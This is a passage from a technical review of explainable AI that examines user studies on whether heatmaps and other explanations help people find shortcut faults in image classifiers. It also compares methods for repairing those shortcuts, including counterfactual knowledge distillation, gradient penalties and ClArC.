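An expert's disagreement is therefore a good reason to run a test, but it cannot replace the result. When no test is possible, the decision to call a difference a fault should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A hospital that cannot try a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from outside the hospital should treat an unexplained dependence on the area around the lungs as a fault. The maintainer of a program that answers questions about tennis courts can leave an odd heatmap alone until wrong answers appear.

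## How well people find faults with explanations

The procedure described so far assumes that explanations help people notice faults they would otherwise miss. The dermatologist who rejected a skin classifier after half an hour with its explanations is an encouraging example, but one case without a comparison group can't establish this. Larger experiments have had mixed results, partly because they measured different things.

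An explanation can improve one of four outcomes, namely trust, understanding, the accuracy of the joint decision, or detection of a fault, without improving the others. Suppose a dermatologist uses the ruler classifier and sees a heatmap with each prediction. Trust is how willing the dermatologist is to rely on the classifier. Understanding is the ability to predict its output for a new photograph. The accuracy of the joint decision is how often the dermatologist reaches the right diagnosis with its help. Detection is noticing that the classifier relies on the ruler. In a clinic where doctors still place rulers beside worrying lesions, the dermatologist could make better diagnoses by following the classifier and never notice the fault.

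### Maintainers looking for bugs

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a faulty bird classifier. The researchers had chosen the training pictures so that it would learn to rely on the wrong features. Every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, for example, and the classifier recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them. Participants could look at heatmaps, lists of the features the classifier used for each species, and notes on the features an expert would use.

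Participants got one point for finding a bug and suggesting a suitable correction, and half a point for finding the bug alone. They scored 3.5 on average, and the best found seven bugs. Some corrections were quite specific. The classifier had learned that pine grosbeaks are red, which is true only of the males, so several participants proposed treating males and females as separate classes.

People were much less successful at finding faults behind correct answers, which are the faults that explanations are most needed for. Most started with the classifier's mistakes and worked backwards. They didn't consider whether the classifier might be right for a bad reason until the researchers prompted them, although some came across such a case by accident.

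Some participants also misread the explanations by assuming that any feature the classifier used in its correct answers must be relevant, and so dismissed the features behind its wrong answers as irrelevant. They reconsidered when warned about this assumption. One participant decided from a few pictures that the classifier relied too much on colour, then looked at more pictures to confirm this and stopped searching for other bugs.

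The study had no group working without explanations, so we don't know how many of the bugs people would have found from the pictures and error counts alone. In the second part of the session, the researchers also directed everyone to four failures, which probably raised the scores.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. These are the median ratings for three ways of making the heatmap (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the picture):

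| Classifier | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. Most said the heatmap for the classifier that relied on the background did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended that classifier. The researchers conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions. This seems too strong for the background shortcut, since that classifier's median rating was two points below the sound classifier's with two of the three methods, and the heatmap was the most common reason people gave. But every participant saw heatmaps, so part of the drop may have come from the predictions.

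The follow-up in 2022 added a group that saw only predictions. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and told some of them that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. Besides SmoothGrad, they tried TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that somebody has named in advance, and a method that shows the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction. The scale was the same as before:

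| Shown to participants | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions and had no warning rated the faulty classifier as highly as the sound one. All three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating to 3, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, so people had become unsure of the classifier without rejecting it. The influential training pictures also lowered the rating of the sound classifier, which suggests that they made people warier in general more than they helped them detect the fault. The faulty classifier's median rating fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning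 and TCAV scores.

A one-point difference in these medians is weak evidence on its own. People given a warning but no explanation rated the faulty classifier a point higher than the sound one, for no obvious reason. The ratings also measure detection only indirectly, because someone might notice the shortcut but consider it unimportant.

### Doctors and the public

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were shown model predictions, some from a deliberately biased model that might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, and the heatmaps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

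Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but the confidence interval for this difference ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have recovered nothing. Most of the harm remained even though these clinicians had the medical knowledge to see that bone density is no sign of pneumonia.

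In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that used experts' own vocabulary rather than heatmaps. They gave 116 dermatologists a program that named the visible signs behind its diagnosis and marked where they were. Compared with the program's diagnosis alone, these explanations significantly increased the dermatologists' trust in the program and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

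The largest recent experiments also concern skin disease. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with and without the help of an AI classifier. The researchers picked the photographs so that the classifier was always right on ten and wrong on two. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect depended on what people saw beside the prediction (changes in percentage points):

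| Shown with the prediction | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Reasons written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped people more when the classifier was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the classifier more often without helping them recognise its mistakes. The written reasons had the largest overall benefit (7.7 points, against 4.8 for confidence alone), but only because the classifier was usually right. Compared with confidence alone, they added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so their advantage would disappear on a set of cases where it was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3). People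 reviewing a model for faults will often be looking at such a set.

GPT-4V, an older language model that accepts pictures, wrote the reasons, which supported whatever the classifier had predicted. When the classifier called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. That is a textbook sign of melanoma, so the explanation was highly plausible, but it did not describe how the classifier had reached its prediction.

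In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians gave up to three possible diagnoses for each picture. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and the classifier raised this by 21.5 points. Its wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that experience protected the physicians from being misled. This may be partly true, but their accuracy without AI was already so low that it could not fall much. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway could accept a wrong suggestion without lowering accuracy.

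The researchers gave 320 medical students the same pictures to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. The students appeared to follow the classifier more, and a larger share of them counted as "deferential", meaning they were right only when the classifier was right. But someone who ignored the classifier could also meet this definition if they found the pictures it got wrong hard too. The difference between the groups is therefore weaker evidence about the role of expertise than it seems.

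The physicians were no more accurate with explanations than with the bare prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction and its confidence, and by 17.7 points with the written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians who saw the written reasons did have a better idea of when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

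### Predicting what a model will do

Some researchers measure understanding by asking people to predict a model's output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues ran such a test online with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied a few pictures with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for new pictures without heatmaps. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, which contain no information about the model.

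In the first task, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, as Ribeiro and colleagues' model did. By the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the model's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps and 61.4% for those with the uninformative maps. Integrated gradients helped less, at 73.2%. These results are the best evidence that heatmaps can teach people what a model depends on. The scores with the uninformative maps rule out the possibility that people improved only because any coloured overlay makes them pay more attention.

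The third task used everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, and no method helped significantly. People who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 54.1% in the last round, compared with 58.8% for people who had not. In the first task, it was enough to know which part of the image the model used, because that part was the snow. When a model confuses two similar objects, the location alone doesn't explain the error. Colin and colleagues found that how hard it is to see what a highlighted area represents predicted such failures better than standard faithfulness measures did.

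A high score on this test doesn't mean that someone has noticed a fault in the model. Someone can learn that the model predicts "wolf" when there is snow, and predict its outputs perfectly, without considering whether that is a good rule. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would use the model.

An explanation also has to be quite accurate before people can learn from it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. Each line contained a peak or a dip that determined its class, hidden among random peaks and dips of similar size, and a heatmap showed where to look. In one group the highlighted region matched the decisive part exactly. In the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50:

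| Overlap | Average accuracy | Effect size against full overlap | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.63 | −0.31 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.54 | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.53 | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a value of 0.8 is usually considered large. The difference between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. At 70%, the heatmap still covered most of the decisive part, but people did little better than chance. This is a reason to check faithfulness before giving a heatmap to an expert, since an error that looks moderate can remove most of the heatmap's value.

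Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the classifications correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Twelve of the 23 could name the pattern the model used, nine named a wrong one, and two reported none. An expert who predicts a model well may therefore give the maintainer a wrong account of what the model uses. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading.

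### Satisfaction without information

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In the same experiment, 59% of participants with perfect heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 37% of those with the worst heatmaps, whose predictions were barely better than chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated only weakly with prediction accuracy, at 0.24 or less on average. The correlations were clearly higher only when the heatmaps were fully correct, which users normally can't know.

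Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested deliberately uninformative explanations. They asked 189 people, in three equal groups, to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security payments. After each practice question, everyone saw the right answer. One group also read an informative explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read an uninformative one, such as a statement that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. The third group read no explanation.

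In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years for the informative group, 3.05 for the empty group and 2.87 for the group that had received no explanations. The informative group did significantly better than the empty group. It also earned a significantly larger accuracy bonus than the group that had received no explanations, but the difference in error between those two groups fell just short of significance. The group people were in had a modest effect, explaining about 6% of the variation in error.

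Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that supplied them. Judged by satisfaction alone, the empty explanations would have looked like a success, although they taught people nothing. People who were more satisfied with the practice session did tend to have lower error on the test (a correlation of −0.39), but that may only mean that people who did well felt good about their practice. Shymanski and colleagues measured how well people learned a task from a system that was always right, so the result doesn't show whether informative explanations would have revealed a fault.

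### The order of the cases

Reviewers usually see explanations one after another, and early ones could affect how they judge later ones. An experiment by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system succeed at first relied on it too much, while those who saw early errors underestimated it. If the same happened in reviews, the feedback would depend partly on which cases came first.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues looked for this effect in two experiments with 713 people (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, 2025). Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked a face an AI had found. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. No AI was involved, so the researchers could control when the errors appeared.

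In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the AI's boxes were correct. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread. All three groups corrected the boxes nearly equally well, with people's boxes covering 75% or 76% of the face on average. The order of the errors had a clear effect only on misplaced boxes in difficult photographs. There, people who had seen many errors early deferred to the AI slightly less, and their boxes overlapped the AI's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. Ratings of trust and accuracy did not differ between groups, so a questionnaire would not have revealed this small change in behaviour.

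In the second experiment, participants believed that the AI had been updated between two sessions. The AI's accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second, and had at most a tiny effect on the quality of their corrections. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

These results suggest that order has little effect, but faults were easier to recognize in this task than in most reviews, because everybody knows what a face is and can see when a box is misplaced. Order might matter more when a reviewer has to decide whether skin outside a lesion is a shortcut or a useful signal.

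### Organising a review

Few of these experiments compared ways of organising a review, so much of the practical advice is inference:

| Practice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tell reviewers what kind of shortcut to look for | Tested | Led to rejection of the faulty model only with TCAV |
| Judge the case before seeing the AI's answer | Tested on diagnosis, not on fault-finding | No clear effect on final accuracy |
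| Spread good and bad explanations evenly | Tested | Order had small effects |
| Test reviewers' performance instead of asking about satisfaction | Tested | Empty explanations satisfied people equally |
| Hide the model's verdict and shuffle the items | Inferred | No comparison with an open review |
| Use several reviewers | Inferred | People differ widely with the same explanation |
| Mix in models with known faults | Inferred | Useful in experiments, untested in practice |

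The evidence on judging first comes from Xu and colleagues. Half of their participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's answer, and the other half saw the answer first and then reconsidered with it hidden. The abstract reports worse outcomes for the second group when the classifier was wrong. However, the main analysis found no difference in final accuracy for the public (0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.6) or for the physicians, though the interval for physicians was much wider. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the classifier's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

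An expert reviewing explanations could do the equivalent by writing down, before seeing the heatmap, which features should matter and what result would count as a fault. None of these experiments tried this. It takes little time and should make it harder to justify a highlighted patch after seeing it, as the participant who kept confirming the colour bias did. Hiding the verdict, as DeGrave and colleagues did in their audit of skin classifiers, has a similar purpose.

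The reason to use several reviewers is that people vary so much. Three dermatologists who rated the explanations in the skin-disease experiments agreed only moderately on which were correct (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). In the experiment with wavy lines, 45% of people learned to predict well from a perfect heatmap. If three reviewers each succeeded independently at that rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. Real reviewers share training and blind spots, so the true figure would be lower, and the maintainer would still need an intervention test to find out which reviewer was right.

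Testing reviewers on models with known faults would show whether a review can detect faults. Suppose a maintainer gives a reviewer ten models with planted shortcuts and ten without. If the reviewer rejects eight of the faulty models and only one of the sound ones, they can usually tell the two apart. If they also reject seven of the sound models, the explanations have mostly made them suspicious of models in general. Some of the planted shortcuts should produce correct answers on every case the reviewer sees, because the practitioners with the bird classifier tended to miss faults of that kind.

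## Correcting the model and testing the correction

When a dependence is a fault, the maintainer can change the training data, the training objective, the model's internal representation, or only its last layer. Some of these repairs require people to list the pictures that contain the cue, some require them to outline the cue, and counterfactual knowledge distillation requires them to judge thousands of edited pictures.

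Researchers usually judge a repair by its effect on accuracy within groups, where each group is a combination of label and cue. The ruler classifier has four groups: melanomas with and without a ruler, and harmless lesions with and without one. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four accuracies, and worst group accuracy is the lowest. Because this classifier's predictions depend only on the ruler, it is always right about two groups and always wrong about the other two. Its average group accuracy is therefore 50% and its worst group accuracy is 0%. Yet its ordinary accuracy is 98% if only two in a hundred photographs belong to the groups it gets wrong.

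### Changing the data

The most direct repair is to remove the cue from the training pictures and retrain. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) recommends this when the maintainer already knows the cue. But removal can leave a trace that the new classifier uses instead. If software covers every ruler with a grey box, for example, the box predicts melanoma as well as the ruler did. The software that removed skulls from brain scans created a shortcut in much the same way.

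In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) looked for a cleaner way to remove a cue. They put a watermark (a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature) on every 6 in a collection of handwritten digits. Their method, DictXAI, describes each picture as a sum of small stroke patterns from a learned dictionary and attributes the network's decision to those patterns. They then subtracted the patterns that overlapped most with the watermark, which left most of the digit intact, and trained a new network on the cleaned pictures.

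The researchers tested the new networks on digits where the watermark was equally common in every class. The networks' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of networks trained on clean pictures for the stripe, 0.0 for the dotted line and 0.2 for the signature. The same procedure with relevance propagation, which blanked out pixels, did less well. Four other attribution methods did not improve on the uncorrected network for the stripe and the dotted line.

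These are the best results over many removal amounts, and a maintainer would need unbiased test data to tell which amount was best. The software was also given a mask marking the watermark's exact location, which in practice a person would have to find. It is also easier to separate a watermark from pen strokes on a plain background than to separate a ruler from skin.

Another option is to rebalance the data by collecting more melanomas without rulers and more harmless lesions with rulers. This works if enough such cases exist. If there are only eight, a network can memorise them and keep using the ruler for everything else.

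### Counterfactuals with corrected labels

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, creates the missing cases. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. For the ruler classifier, it would work like this:

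1. Train a diffusion model on the photographs, so that software can edit them realistically.
2. Take a photograph, such as a melanoma beside a ruler, and edit it until the classifier's decision changes to "benign".
3. Show the original and the edit to a dermatologist, who decides whether the lesion itself has changed class.
4. If only the ruler has gone and the lesion still looks like a melanoma, add the edit to the training data with the label "melanoma". If the lesion now looks harmless, discard the edit.
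5. Do this for the whole collection and retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.
6. Generate counterfactuals for the validation photographs and calculate the feedback accuracy, which is the share of edits where the dermatologist agrees that the class changed. Use it to choose between versions of the classifier and to decide when to stop.

The photograph added in step 4 shows a melanoma without a ruler, a combination the collection lacked. The dermatologist doesn't have to name the cue, outline it or know that it exists. This is useful for cues that an outline can't isolate, such as an object's size or the colour of a whole picture. Delzer and Bender note that CFKD can work even when every training picture fits the misleading pattern, whereas the other repairs they tested need at least a few exceptions.

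The main drawback is the time experts must spend judging pairs. At four edits per picture, a collection of 1,000 pictures produces 4,000 pairs. The dermatologists who audited the skin classifiers took half an hour over 20 pairs. At that rate the job would take 100 hours, though a yes-or-no answer should be quicker than a written description. Bender and colleagues accept that human teachers become impractical at this scale, and propose replacing them with an "oracle", a second model trained on data without the misleading correlation.

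*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* argues that the method should tolerate a teacher's mistakes as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. This is reassuring if the mistakes are occasional, but if the expert consistently misjudges one kind of lesion, the retrained classifier will learn the same misjudgement.

### Changing the training objective

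Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed correcting the explanation during training. An expert marks the features that should not matter, and the training procedure penalises the model's gradient for those features. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write the loss for one case as

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × Σ (mᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ)² + β × Σ θⱼ²

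The first term is the error on the label. In the second, mᵢ is 1 for a feature the expert has ruled out and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The third term keeps the model's weights θⱼ small.

In the ruler example, the dermatologist rules out R. The score 2D + B + 3R − 3 rises by 3 for each unit of R, so the penalty is 3² × λ = 9λ. Reducing the ruler's weight to 1 lowers the penalty to λ, and reducing it to 0 removes the penalty. Because the ruler predicts the label well in the training data, a small λ will leave some of that weight. Without the ruler, no lesion scores above 0, so the constant also has to change. Ordinary training on the labels adjusts it.

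A penalty on the probability would work less evenly. The slope of the probability is 3p(1 − p), so the penalty is 0.23λ for the photograph with a melanoma probability of 0.80, but only 0.018λ for the darkest and most irregular lesion beside a ruler, which has a probability of 0.95. The classifier depends on the ruler equally in both photographs, but training would hardly correct it on the second.

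A more serious weakness is that the gradient only describes how the model behaves very close to each training case. Suppose the model replaces 3R with 3 × (3R² − 2R³). Both expressions equal 0 without a ruler and 3 with one, so every prediction stays the same. But the new expression has a slope of zero at both R = 0 and R = 1, so the penalty is zero on every training photograph even though a ruler still adds 3 to the score.

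Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each case, varying only the features that the expert has ruled out. With a neighbourhood of 0.5 around R = 1, the curve above has a slope of up to 4.5 and no longer escapes the penalty. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a large network, so the researchers estimate it by random sampling or by a directed search, or calculate an upper limit that it cannot exceed. These are the worst group accuracies for the version with the upper limit, with average group accuracy in brackets:

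| Data | No repair | Ross penalty | Neighbourhood penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a planted cue | 22.4 (63.9) | 85.4 (92.2) | 94.7 (97.0) |
| Skin images with a planted cue | 48.4 (50.3) | 68.3 (68.4) | 78.1 (78.2) |
| Skin lesions, some with coloured patches | 51.7 (82.0) | 63.0 (72.5) | 71.5 (85.4) |
| Photographs of plants | 52.5 (70.8) | 64.8 (74.5) | 82.3 (82.7) |

The new penalty did better on all four, although results on the real photographs varied considerably between training runs. On film reviews with a planted cue, the directed search raised worst-group accuracy from 0.1% to 83.0%, compared with 64.7% for the Ross penalty. The researchers found that outlines for a fifth of the training examples can be enough, which reduces the work for the experts who have to draw them.

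Tao and Shokri are more sceptical of such penalties, because a model discouraged from using the wrong features does not necessarily learn to use the right ones. In their experiments, the Ross penalty rarely did better than training on labels alone. They suggest that attributions are an unreliable target and that the two parts of the loss can push the weights in opposite directions. They instead alternate between two training stages. The first trains the network on labels as usual. The second gives it only the region that an expert considers sufficient, and adjusts an extra layer so that the whole picture produces internal features similar to those from the region alone.

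The test of what the networks had learned used new pictures instead of heatmaps. Networks trained to tell triangular-headed foxes from round-headed cats had to classify plain triangles and circles. With 100 training pictures, average accuracy was 62.3% with labels only, 60.6% with the Ross penalty and 81.3% with the two-stage method. The two-stage method's advantage shrank with more data and disappeared in one comparison with 1,000 pictures and unequal class sizes. These results are compatible with those of Ghitu and colleagues, whose data mostly contained a strong, known shortcut that the penalty could suppress.

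Two other objectives avoid the input gradient. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*, generate a counterfactual for each scan during training and penalise any change outside the region that a radiologist marked. If removing a ruler reverses the diagnosis, the ruler's pixels count towards the penalty even where the gradient is flat. The counterfactual search has to run again as the model changes, which takes a lot of computation. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) uses no explanations. It gives more weight during training to the groups with the largest errors, but someone has to label every picture with its group.

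### Changing the internal representation

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) looks for the cue inside the network. It takes pictures of a single class and measures how the activity in one layer differs between those with the cue and those without. This gives a direction v that represents the cue. Using a single class helps keep the disease itself out of v.

Projective ClArC then removes that direction from every picture. It replaces the layer's activity a with

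a − v × [v · (a − z)]

where v has length 1 and z is the average activity for pictures without the cue. The correction needs only a few seconds to compute.

Suppose the ruler classifier first computes two numbers, the lesion evidence 2D + B and the ruler R, and then combines them into a score. The photograph has the values (1.4, 1), and photographs without a ruler average (1.1, 0). If v is exactly the ruler's direction, (0, 1), the projection produces (1.4, 0). The score falls to −1.6, as it did when we removed the ruler from the picture. But the classifier now never reports melanoma, so the maintainer has to refit the later layers as well.

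The direction may also be slightly wrong. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection produces (0.81, 0.22), which removes more than 40% of the lesion evidence and leaves about a fifth of the ruler signal. This can easily happen when the software estimates v from a few pictures, or when the network represents the cue and the disease in overlapping ways.

A later variant, Right Reason ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to v instead of changing the activity directly. This is the Ross penalty applied to an internal layer, so it can also suppress a cue that has no specific location in the image, such as a colour cast. The penalty can also be limited to particular classes, whereas the projection removes the direction even for classes where the feature is relevant.

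In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) make a smaller change. They take a picture with the cue and a copy from which somebody has erased it, then edit the weights of one layer so that the first picture produces the activity the second already produces. To choose the layer, they apply integrated gradients along the path from the picture with the cue to the clean copy. Each layer's attributions add up to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared, and the software picks the one where an edit should have the most effect.

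One cleaned picture was often enough to correct the model. On a benchmark of everyday objects with a planted pattern, the original network correctly classified 100% of pictures with the pattern and 94.4% of clean pictures of the same class. After an edit with one pair of pictures, the figures were 96.2% and 94.3%, and with 20 pairs they were 94.4% and 94.3%. On harmless skin lesions, where coloured patches were the cue, an edit with ten cleaned photographs reduced the accuracy gap between photographs with and without patches from 26 points to 1.5. Accuracy without patches stayed at about 61%, so the edit removed most of the benefit of the patches but did not make the classifier better at recognising lesions.

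### Refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the repair that needs the least computation, is based on the assumption that the network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight. It freezes every layer except the last and refits that layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. This takes a few epochs (passes through the data) and adds no new settings to choose. Ideally the pictures should be new to the network, because if it has already memorised them, it makes no errors on them and the refit has nothing to correct.

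### Nine tests with scarce data

Delzer and Bender compared five of these repairs in conditions meant to resemble medicine, where data are limited and the misleading correlation is strong. They used five datasets:

- Squares: judge whether a small square is dark or bright, with background brightness as the cue.
- Smiling: recognise smiling faces, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue.
- Blond: recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue.
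- Camelyon17: detect breast cancer in tissue images, with the colour typical of each hospital as the cue.
- Follicles: tell resting from growing egg follicles by their cell layers, with follicle size as the cue.

Each of the first four came in two variants. In the symmetric variant, the cue matched the label in 98% of pictures in both classes. In the asymmetric variant, one class had the same 98% imbalance and the other was evenly split. Each variant had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, so a minority group had 8 for training and 2 for validation. Follicles kept its natural correlation and had somewhat more data, for nine variants in all.

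The researchers trained one small network for each variant and applied every repair to it. These are the average group accuracies on much larger test sets for the first four datasets, and on a tenth of the pictures for Follicles:

| Variant | No repair | CFKD | Right Reason ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
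| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
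| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine variants, but in only four when measured by worst group accuracy. It raised worst group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3% on the symmetric squares. On the symmetric smiling faces, it reached 51.2%, which was the highest of any repair but close to chance.

On the asymmetric tissue images, worst group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD, but rose to 75.6% with Group DRO. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited images and could not find why accuracy fell with CFKD. The edits seemed plausible to them, but they say that judging such images takes expert knowledge. A hospital could face the same problem, with no obvious setting to change and a slow, expensive procedure to repeat.

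Having only two validation pictures per minority group hurt most of the other repairs. A single picture changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points, so the choice between candidate repairs was partly luck. The choice was also unreliable for Follicles, which had more validation pictures. The selected version of projective ClArC scored 76.6%, while a rejected version that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%. Right Reason ClArC suffered most because it has many settings and small changes to them had large effects.

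Every repair in the table except CFKD used the true group labels, which a maintainer seldom has. The researchers therefore tried to obtain labels with SpRAy, which clusters attributions. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five variants: both versions of Squares, the symmetric smiling faces, the asymmetric tissue images and Follicles. Most repairs did worse with these labels than with the true ones. On Follicles, Right Reason ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network. Projective ClArC improved slightly to 78.3%, probably more because of the unreliable selection than because of the labels.

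CFKD needed no group labels, but it had the advantage of a model, trained on a balanced version of each dataset without the misleading correlation, that judged its counterfactuals in place of a human expert. A maintainer with such data could use that model or train on the data directly. The experiment therefore shows that CFKD can transfer good judgements to a biased network. It did not test whether a pathologist could make those judgements reliably on synthetic tissue, how long this would take, how often two pathologists would disagree, or how much their errors would reduce the gain. The feedback accuracy used to choose the final network came from the same model, so this way of choosing is also untested with people.

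Bender also helped develop CFKD. The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures that the network had usually memorised. Each variant had only one starting network, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The large gains on Squares and Smiling are better evidence, as is the modest benefit of projective ClArC, the only explanation-based repair that helped in every variant.

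### How a repair can mislead

A repair can improve a model's attributions without removing its dependence on the shortcut. In the ruler example, the flat curve satisfies the penalty at every training case, but the dependence remains. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found in synthetic and real experiments that information about a shortcut can persist in a model's other concepts after regularization, where the model can still exploit it. The risk is greatest when the shortcut correlates with other inputs or with the output. A clean heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a repair removed the dependence, especially if the repair trained the model to produce clean heatmaps.

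Penalising one shortcut can make the model rely on another. If rulers and pen marks always appear together and the maintainer penalises only the ruler, training can move all the weight from the ruler to the pen mark without changing any prediction on the training data. The ruler's attribution is then zero, and erasing the ruler from a photograph does not change the score. Both results are correct, but the classifier still fails on melanomas without pen marks.

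Real datasets contain such spare cues. When Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on the symmetric tissue images, it grouped some of them by a black bar that covered part of the image. The bar appeared only in healthy samples from one hospital, so a network corrected to stop relying on colour could have started relying on the bar instead. CFKD could even create a new cue, because if most of the edited images it adds have the same label, traces of the image generator will predict that label.

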